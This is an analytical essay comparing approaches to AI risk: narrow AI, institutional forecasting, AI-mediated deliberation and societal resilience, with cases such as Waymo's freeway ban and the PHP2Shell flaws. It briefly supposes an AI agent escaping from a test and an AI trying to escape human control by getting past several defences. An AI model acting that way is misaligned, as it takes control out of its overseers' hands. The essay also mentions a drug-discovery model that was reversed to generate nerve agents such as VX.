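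A narrow system can still be very dangerous. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked for a company that used AI to find new medicines, and their model normally penalised toxic molecules. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX (*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, 2022). The model was narrow and took no actions outside the computer. Aguirre would likewise regulate an expert virology system more strictly than other narrow systems.

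### Waymo

Waymo's driverless taxis are a good test of how well people can supervise a narrow system. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

Waymo chose the comparison and has an interest in the result. But US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so outsiders can check much of the count. The figure is weaker evidence about deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

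On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The department said cars had kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

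Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. If so, its injury statistics would not include them. A system with an excellent average record can still repeat a specific mistake that could kill a road worker, so the department had good reason to look beyond the average.

The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), and it lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Although the order applied only in California, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its only other freeway markets (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

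Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. The department could restrict the cars on one kind of road because driving divides naturally by place and conditions. A regulator would find it much harder to separate one use of a general model from the rest.

However, the permits are an AI-specific rule, since California requires them only because the car drives itself. Waymo is therefore evidence that narrow AI and AI-specific rules work well together, not that narrow AI makes such rules unnecessary.

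### Why agents win customers

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen disputes the claim that developers will prefer tools and gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete them.

One is economic. Suppose an AI system and the person who approves its decisions each take five minutes. Even an infinitely fast AI system would only cut the total from ten minutes to five, and saving the other five would require removing the person. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments that allowed teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved on the computer's play. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

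His other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, run experiments and correct its own errors. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained.

Branwen also doubts that tools are as passive as they look. Google Maps only gives advice, but so many drivers follow it that it changes traffic. As people come to trust a tool, they check its answers less, until their approval is a formality.

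Drexler anticipated part of this. He accepts that speed can favour letting AI systems make tactical decisions, but thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy and that senior people will want to keep their authority. He also argues that developers can train a system by letting it act and still sell a product that does one bounded task. AlphaGo supports this point, since its practice produced a program that only played Go.

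Drexler is probably right about chief executives, but most paid work isn't strategic. A customer who wants a program repaired overnight doesn't want to approve every command. Leading developers now sell their models as agents, contrary to Karnofsky's expectation that AI would stay in tool mode by default. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand.

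Branwen's argument does much less damage to narrow training. Waymo's cars are agents, and they compete by doing one job well.

### Whether narrow AI can prevail without a rule

Narrow systems can win particular markets even without a rule against general AI. They are often cheaper to run, and Aguirre observes that companies already "distil" large models into smaller, specialised ones for this reason. General law helps a little, because rules based on intended use, such as medical-device law, are easier to apply to a tumour detector than to a chatbot. Governments could also fund research on systems like AlphaFold.

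None of this stops anyone from building general AI. Distillation depends on it, because someone must first train the large model that the narrow one is distilled from. General agents can also use narrow systems as tools, so better narrow systems may make general ones more valuable. If most developers gave up general models, the free-rider problem would return, since a company that kept building them would gain the customers the others had turned away.

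Preventing general AI would therefore take a binding rule that applies only to AI. People who favour narrow AI as a way to avoid AI-specific law would thus need at least one such law. Branwen accepts that legal regulation might slow or stop the spread of agents, but he expects the commercial pressure to remain.

The rule would be difficult to write and maintain. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, a developer could get almost 100 times as much out of the same number of calculations after five years, so the cap would have to keep falling. He also says the United States and China would both have to decide against building superintelligence, and then agree on how to verify that neither was building it.

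Strict liability for highly capable general agents is a weaker rule that might still help. Developers could still build these agents, but narrow or passive designs would become relatively cheaper. This too would probably need legislation.

### Speed and scope

Narrow AI is slow to build. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened fully driverless rides to the public in 2020. Another task, such as flying a plane, would need its own data and tests, while a general model may acquire several new skills in its next release. Regulators can act much faster once a narrow system is in use. For example, California's freeway restriction was already in force when the department announced it on 17 November.

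Training an AI system only for a narrow task protects both its users and other people from harms that require abilities it lacks. A robotaxi can't write malware for a criminal, however he words the request. But it can still hit a pedestrian, and a narrow chemistry model can still design a poison. Building narrow AI also doesn't protect people from the general models other developers have already released, some of which anyone can download.

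## Better forecasting and decision-making in institutions

All the approaches described so far depend on people judging what AI systems can do and how much harm they might cause. OpenAI's staff had to judge whether GPT-6.1 Astra was fit to release, and an insurer has to judge what to charge for an AI insurance policy. When these judgements are wrong, people with good incentives and strong legal powers can still make bad decisions.

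Institutional epistemics is how well organisations form and use beliefs. The argument for improving it is that better methods give an organisation more accurate beliefs, its leaders adopt them and make better decisions, and AI turns out better as a result. The effort is wasted if any of these steps fails. Success would help with dangers that no law covers, and would weaken Dickinson's argument that lawmakers should hold back because they cannot predict far enough ahead.

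### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a new model may help criminals attack hospitals. An agency can spend $10 million repairing hospital software to prevent an attack that would cause $100 million in losses. It thinks the probability of an attack is either 5% or 20%, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 12.5%, so the expected loss from doing nothing is $12.5 million. The repairs cost less than that, so the agency does better to make them.

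Suppose a forecaster can tell the agency which probability is correct. If it is 5%, the agency does nothing and expects to lose $5 million. If it is 20%, the agency spends $10 million to repair the software. Its average cost falls to $7.5 million, so the forecast is worth $2.5 million. But if the agency makes the repair regardless of the forecast, it still pays $10 million and the forecast is worth nothing.

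| What the agency does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Never acts | $12.5 million |
| Always acts | $10 million |
| Follows a forecaster who picks the correct probability 80% of the time | $9 million |
| Follows a perfect forecaster | $7.5 million |

A forecaster who picks correctly less than two-thirds of the time is no use here, because the agency would do better to act every time. A biased forecaster can cost the agency more than having no forecast. If the agency trusts a forecaster who reports 8% when the true probability is 20%, and 2% when it is 5%, it will never act and will pay $12.5 million on average.

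### The IARPA tournaments

The best evidence that methods can improve forecasting accuracy comes from tournaments run between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Teams led by university researchers gave probabilities for nearly 500 questions about world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. Most questions had an answer within a year.

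IARPA scored forecasts by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores were better. In the simplest version of this score, a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance gets 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time, and moving away from 50% is likely to improve on that only when the forecaster has good grounds for it.

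The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that it beat IARPA's benchmark, the average forecast of a separate crowd, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

The project also experimented on its volunteers. About an hour of training improved their accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. The training taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Volunteers the project placed in teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes this research as the strongest randomised evidence on whether teams beat individuals, but the company sells the work of forecasters the project discovered.

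The project put the top 2% of its volunteers, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. It then combined everyone's forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense because forecasters know different things. If five forecasters each have a separate reason to think a coup is 70% likely, their reasons together justify a forecast above 70%.

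None of this is expensive, and a regulator could copy most of it. But the method needs questions that have clear answers and will be settled fairly soon. A government can use it to estimate how likely a Chinese developer is to publish a certain model's weights by June. The method has much less of a track record of predicting whether a safety policy will prevent a disaster in 2035.

### Bots catch up with the professionals

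According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question. AI has made good forecasts much cheaper.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots. Both answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead in each season:

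| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the professionals would lead by about 20 points if they gave 73% to something that happened and the bots gave it 60%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to roughly 60.2% against 60%. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's more than 90% of the time.

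The best individual people are still slightly ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots doesn't help, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points. Metaculus reported that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in the spring but only narrowly won overall, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

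Other comparisons have found similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

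Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity because, it says, the study compared the models with a fixed set of human forecasts, made without the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects that the questions resolved so far favour short-term subjects with plenty of data. The company is defending its business, but its objection to the questions is fair and matters a lot for AI policy.

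Policymakers mostly need to know what will happen *if* they do something. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models were significantly worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts also told Alexander that the models still trailed top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a forecaster estimates that a serious AI accident is more likely in 2028 if Congress passes a licensing law in 2027. The law might be useless, or Congress might pass it only because models had already become more dangerous.

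One remedy is to specify the other causes in the forecast, so that the two cases being compared differ only in the law. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human team to forecast, but an AI system can handle them with more computing. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

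### Forecasts about AI itself

Forecasts of AI progress have a much worse record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most of his forecasting panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed a rate of $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium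 Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, and their median date was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters had said that summer that there was a 5% chance of this happening during the year.

One 5% forecast that goes wrong proves little, because unlikely things happen. But these errors are nearly all in the same direction, which looks like bias. An agency that trusted such forecasts could end up never acting, like the one in the example.

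These errors are less discouraging if they share a cause, as they probably do. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong guess about the trend would then make a whole set of forecasts wrong. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, and regulators care about such effects at least as much as test scores.

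A different survey was much more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Another group had got the same test badly wrong, so an agency would have had to know in advance which group to trust. The survey's big miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Cybench tests hacking skill, which within months was the AI ability that most worried officials in Washington.

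### Whether officials use what they learn

Two large studies of local government show how much good evidence changes what officials do. In one, mayors received research they hadn't seen, and the other followed cities that had produced the evidence themselves.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. Of 1,818 mayors due at a convention, the researchers randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session about tax reminder letters and trials in which they had led more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. The researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality sent reminders. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points, but being invited raised it by only about 4 points because most invited mayors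 didn't attend.

These mayors apparently lacked information they were willing to use. But a reminder letter is cheap and angers few people. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the session might have worked simply by drawing attention to unpaid taxes, or that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists from 2015 to 2019. A typical trial tested whether a simpler letter would get more people to pay a traffic fine. City staff had helped design the trials and had dealt with legal and political obstacles beforehand, so adopting a successful letter should have been easy. But the cities adopted the new version in only 27% of cases, even though they already had the trial results.

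The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. DellaVigna and colleagues had also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results.

| Result of the trial | Share adopted | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 25% (4 of 16) | 11% |
| Positive, but could be chance | 25% (6 of 24) | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% (10 of 33) | 47% |

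Cities adopted 38% of the treatments with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, so the strength of the evidence may have mattered, though the numbers are small. Whether the city already sent the letter mattered far more. When a trial had reworded an existing letter, the city kept the new wording 67% of the time. When the letter itself was new, the city adopted it only 12% of the time, usually because it never sent anything of the kind again. Staff had not forgotten the results, since 14 of 15 remembered them correctly. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main cause was inertia, because an existing letter had a routine and people to send it, and a new one didn't. They estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had.

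For AI, this suggests adding forecasts to decisions that organisations already make routinely. Frontier developers review each model before release, and the June 2026 executive order has the NSA's director help decide which models count as covered. Either process could include an estimate of the probability of serious misuse. A new forecasting office with no specific recipient for its reports would probably fare no better than the new letters did.

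The intelligence services that paid for the IARPA tournaments opened an internal prediction market in 2010 and closed it in 2020. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about why such platforms had not caught on. Interviewees cited bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do.

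There is hardly any evidence on whether organisations that adopt forecasting make better decisions about AI, or whether AI then does less harm. No experiment has compared AI regulators with and without forecasting teams. The argument that forecasting has these benefits rests on examples like the hospital calculation, which are sound within their limits but assume a lot.

### The Habermas Machine

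Forecasts can't settle how much risk of misuse people should accept in return for a useful model, because that is partly a question of values. Some researchers therefore want to improve how groups deliberate as well as how they predict.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mediator out of language models (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. About five people each write a paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible statements of the group's view. Another uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the drafts. The machine counts these predictions as votes and shows the group the leading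 drafts. The members rank them, criticise the winner in writing, and get a revised version.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the statement the others liked best. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements tended to be longer, at 126 words to 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Members' views on the issues also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions.

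The 56–44 preference for the machine over amateurs is modest, and its main advantage may be that it writes in seconds what took people minutes. The experiment also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a group can agree on a false belief about AI as easily as on a true one.

Later work has been less encouraging. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in live discussions in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided up charity donations. The facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, but participants liked having them. The main reason they gave was that the discussion felt more inclusive, though participation was as unequal as before. The facilitators also measurably steered the groups. The task and the AI systems differed from Tessler's, so this does not directly refute the earlier result, but it shows that participants' approval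 is poor evidence that a process is fair.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. However, they were reacting to a description and had not seen what the AI could produce. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes an objection of principle to a critic named Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may make it harder for people to reason for themselves.

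### Knowing and not acting

Officials may understand a forecast and still ignore it. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would most help them adopt letters that had proved successful. A key answer was for their leaders to make it a priority, while stronger evidence and reminders came last. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss safety warnings before the July hack, someone in the company was right about the danger but lacked the power to act on it.

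The hospital example shows how incentives can make an accurate forecast useless. Suppose the model's developer makes the choice and would have to pay only a tenth of the $100 million loss. Even if it knew the probability was 20%, it would expect to lose only $2 million, so it wouldn't spend $10 million on prevention. It would do so only if it had to bear more than half the loss. Better forecasting therefore works best in organisations that already pay for the losses they cause. Liability or a regulator may first have to make other organisations pay.

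Better methods can also serve bad aims. A developer could use a forecasting bot to estimate how likely an inspector is to notice a skipped test, and a government could use one to predict where protests will start. More accurate forecasts should help almost everyone with dangers that nobody wants, such as an agent accidentally escaping from a test, but when one side gains from another's loss, they help whichever side uses them better. This is a weak reason to keep public agencies from using AI forecasts, since companies already sell them to anyone.

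### Reform at the speed of AI

The more worrying objection is that institutions change too slowly. Hjort and colleagues measured the effect of a single meeting 15 to 24 months later. At METR's latest doubling rate, models' time horizons would grow between 18-fold and 100-fold in that time. Public deliberation can take far longer. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how Americans consulted patients and doctors on how to allocate donated kidneys. The process produced a widely praised formula but took 20 years.

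Supporters reply that AI will speed up reform too. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI to make structured discussion possible among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens, but he thinks democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern such discussions. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies another limit, that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save time, but somebody would have to check that the representatives had understood the people they spoke for.

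So far AI has sped up producing advice much more than putting it to use. The American cities already had their results, and getting them sooner would have made little difference. AI forecasts might still help a little, because an official who is already writing a briefing can get a probability within minutes without asking for a budget or a new committee, much as a city department could reword a letter it was sending anyway. But AI forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress, as people have, so their forecasts may be least reliable on the subject an AI regulator most needs them for.

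### Speed and scope

An agency can now get a forecast about a new model on the day of its release, but how quickly it acts on that forecast depends on its leaders. The June directive took effect within hours because senior officials wanted it to. The intelligence services closed their prediction market even though they had had ten years to get used to it.

Forecasting can cover any harm that someone thinks to ask about, whoever causes it and whatever the law says. But it gives nobody new powers, so a British minister with a perfect forecast of a disaster would still lack the statutory power to stop the AI developer. Forecasters also can't put a probability on a danger that nobody has imagined, and a society can prepare for such dangers only by becoming better at absorbing shocks of any kind.

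## General risk management and resilience

Hospitals keep diesel generators in case the power fails. A generator works equally well whether the outage was caused by a storm, a cyberattack or a mistake by an AI agent that manages the grid, so the hospital doesn't need to predict the cause. Organisations and governments have prepared for disruptions in this general way for decades, and some researchers want to rely on the same approach for AI.

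### Risk cycles, emergency plans and resilience

A risk-management cycle is a routine that an organisation repeats for risks of every kind. The best-known version is ISO 31000, an international standard first published in 2009. The organisation decides what it wants to protect and how much risk it will accept. It lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, and then avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk. Later it checks whether this worked. A hospital using this cycle would list an unreliable diagnostic chatbot alongside risks such as flooding and unpaid bills.

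All-hazards emergency planning starts from the response tasks that different emergencies share. Floods, explosions and epidemics have different causes, but all require warning the public, looking after casualties and keeping the radios working. American states and cities therefore usually write one main plan for these tasks and add annexes on what is specific to each hazard.

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning, and the cycle and the plan are procedures that may increase it. A resilient society doesn't always return to its old ways. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system, and adapting, which may change it. A school whose pupils get chatbots to write their essays could cope by buying detection software, or adapt by giving oral exams.

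NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework applies a risk-management cycle to AI. It includes questions such as whether an organisation can explain a system's outputs and whether the system treats some groups unfairly. An organisation using ISO 31000 has to think of those questions itself. All-hazards planning differs more from NIST's framework, because the framework is for organisations that build or use AI, while an emergency manager may have to deal with an accident caused by a company she has never heard of. Resilience measures like hers don't depend on anyone knowing that AI was involved.

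In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) of the research organisation RAND explains where a general emergency plan would fall short. A blackout caused by an AI system might look just like one caused by a thunderstorm, and people would need the same shelters. But ending it might mean shutting down the AI system and clearing bad data out of the power company's computers, rather than removing fallen trees. Firefighters clearly have the authority to cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear whether they could cut off a data centre running a harmful agent alongside hundreds of other customers' programs, or how they would find the right machine. Jackson wants emergency plans and exercises to cover such cases, which amounts to adding an AI annex to the general plan.

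Risk-management cycles of both kinds also work best on harms that people can list and measure. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that regulation built on measurable risk is poorly suited to problems such as declining trust in the media. A hospital can count wrong diagnoses, but it is hard to decide what to count when measuring a country's trust in its media.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

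The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks from AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic new policies.

They object to the usual way of justifying a restriction, which is to weigh its drawbacks against the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. A car insurer can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate them from the deck. Nobody has a comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

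Suppose a licensing law would cost $1 billion a year and reliably prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe. The law is worth having if the catastrophe has more than a 0.1% chance of happening each year. If one expert says the chance is 10% and another says 0.001%, the decision depends on which expert the government asks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the cost of the restriction is just as uncertain, and that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

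They would rather choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI turns out to be wrong. They sort the options into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, helps with shocks of every kind.
- Building technical and institutional capacity makes later defences possible. Examples are research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.
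- Some defences would help whatever AI becomes, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for software developers to use AI to find flaws before attackers do.
- Spreading AI and control over it more widely would prevent dependence on a few companies or a single regulator. This includes promoting competition, releasing open models and having several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They admit that the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For now they would pursue it cautiously, and they want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because governments can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

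Their objection to probabilities is strong where forecasts are least reliable, and forecasters have done badly on AI. But nobody can avoid judging probabilities altogether. Anyone who supports open models while admitting the danger must think superintelligent AI is unlikely, or far enough away to leave time to change course.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on a discussion forum, argues that priorities should depend on probability multiplied by impact, so even an unlikely catastrophe can come first. It also points out that a dangerous system might need to fail only once. But it accepts that the policy conclusions about resilience could still hold if its criticism is right, because it argues that society needs strong defences when AI is so unusual. That agreement is decent evidence that at least some of the "no regret" policies deserve the name.

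### Adapting to AI that people already have

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, but they argue from the falling cost of developing AI. They note that the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, governments have to watch more developers, and eventually perhaps individual citizens.

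They distinguish changing what AI can do, or who can get it, from adapting society to the AI that exists. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Adaptation can work at three points. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write emails that trick a defence company's staff into revealing passwords, the company could:

- avoid the attack, by making its staff's contact details harder to find;
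- defend against it, by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few of them open secret files;
- remedy the damage, by keeping some false documents among the real ones so that a foreign buyer can't trust what it has bought.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep finding risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked, which is close to the ISO cycle applied to a whole country. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can complete the cycle, and that some damage may be permanent. Britain's long fall in smoking is one of their examples of successful adaptation, but societies took decades to act after the harm was widely understood.

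They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That report also describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Much of the case for resilience therefore relies on reasoning and on experience with other dangers.

### Jackson's marathon

Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Companies are now adding fast and sometimes unpredictable AI agents to such systems. The accidents Jackson has in mind could cost millions to billions of dollars but would fall short of a national catastrophe.

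Jackson argues that resilience, which most writers treat as a matter of safety, could also decide which countries and companies gain most from AI. The first country to develop advanced AI benefits earliest, but it also bears the costs of accidents. A runner-up that handles accidents slightly better might overtake it. In his example, the runner-up's accident costs are 5% lower.

His graphs have no units, so the figures here are invented. AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts two years late.

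| Winner's accident costs a year | Winner's net gain | Runner-up's net gain | When the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After about 360 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about six years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | From the start |

The advantage is enormous if accidents wipe out most of AI's benefits and trivial if they don't. Jackson says much the same, and he considers the incidents so far relatively modest, which puts the world nearer the top row. His argument therefore works better as a reason to insure against a bad future than as a prediction of who will win.

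Many of the measures Jackson suggests are cheap. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces ten unwanted deliveries rather than ten thousand. A power company can keep manual controls, and a person whose agent manages her money can keep a second account that the agent can't access. He compares these limits to firebreaks, which stop a small fire from spreading.

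He also sees why a company might spend nothing on precautions. If a careless supplier's agent can bring down everyone connected to it, a careful company gets less for its money. Researchers worried about the same problem in protecting infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Preventing harm and recovering from it

Jackson says that his paper is not an argument against prevention. Prevention and recovery can be combined to reduce expected loss. If there is a 10% chance of losing 100, the expected loss is 10. Prevention that halves the probability cuts the expected loss to 5, and so does recovery that halves the damage. Doing both cuts it to 2.5.

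| | Expected loss if people can limit the damage | Expected loss if the damage is total and irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Halve the probability | 5 | 5 |
| Prepare to halve the damage | 5 | 10 |
| Do both | 2.5 | 5 |

For ordinary accidents, a government could reasonably choose whichever measure is cheaper. Once it has taken one, the other saves only 2.5, so it may not be worth buying. Preparing to recover from a catastrophe achieves nothing if recovery is impossible. Repeated risk makes this worse, because a country might get through several floods in a decade, but one unrecoverable disaster is enough to cause permanent loss. With a 10% risk every year, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is about 65%.

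This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks resilience is enough. The best reply is that people can strengthen defences along many of the paths to catastrophe. For Narayanan and Kapoor, resilience includes reducing the chance that a shock, such as a newly released model, leads to any harm. They argue that limits on access to dangerous materials and equipment work against bioterrorists whether or not AI helped them.

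A hypothetical terrorist group must design a deadly virus, obtain the DNA to make it, and release it before being caught. If the group has a 20% chance of succeeding at each step, its overall chance is 0.8%. An AI model that raises its chance of designing the virus to 80% raises the overall chance to 3.2%. If DNA suppliers then screen their orders and cut the group's chance of obtaining the DNA from 20% to 5%, the overall chance falls back to 0.8% without any change to the model.

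The reply is good, but it relies on a broader meaning of "resilience". Screening DNA orders can prevent a pandemic but does nothing to help a society recover from one, so in the table it belongs with halving the probability. The example does show that prevention doesn't have to mean restricting AI.

The reply also assumes that AI helps with only some of the steps. If the model raised the chance of success at each of the three steps to 80%, the group's overall chance would be 51%. Screening that cut the chance at the second step to a quarter of that level would still leave an overall chance of about 13%. An AI system that was trying to escape human control, and was better at planning than the people defending against it, might get past several defences at once. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the most speculative danger they discuss. People who take it more seriously have good reason to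 want controls on the AI itself.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two related flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites, tested society's defences against AI-assisted hacking. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run programs on somebody else's server. One arose if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, when PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

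The foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, had known about that flaw since an audit in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, because each option might break existing software or cause new problems. Nobody had yet found a way to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work kept stalling (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026). The foundation later called this "a structural failure" (Constantin, *A structural failure*, 2026).

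In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif developed working attacks, partly with AI, and reported the flaws on 11 August. OpenAI and two other security companies found the same flaws through their own audits. The foundation made the repair its top priority and arranged for the biggest web hosts to get it in secret, so they could protect a large share of the internet before attackers learned of the flaws.

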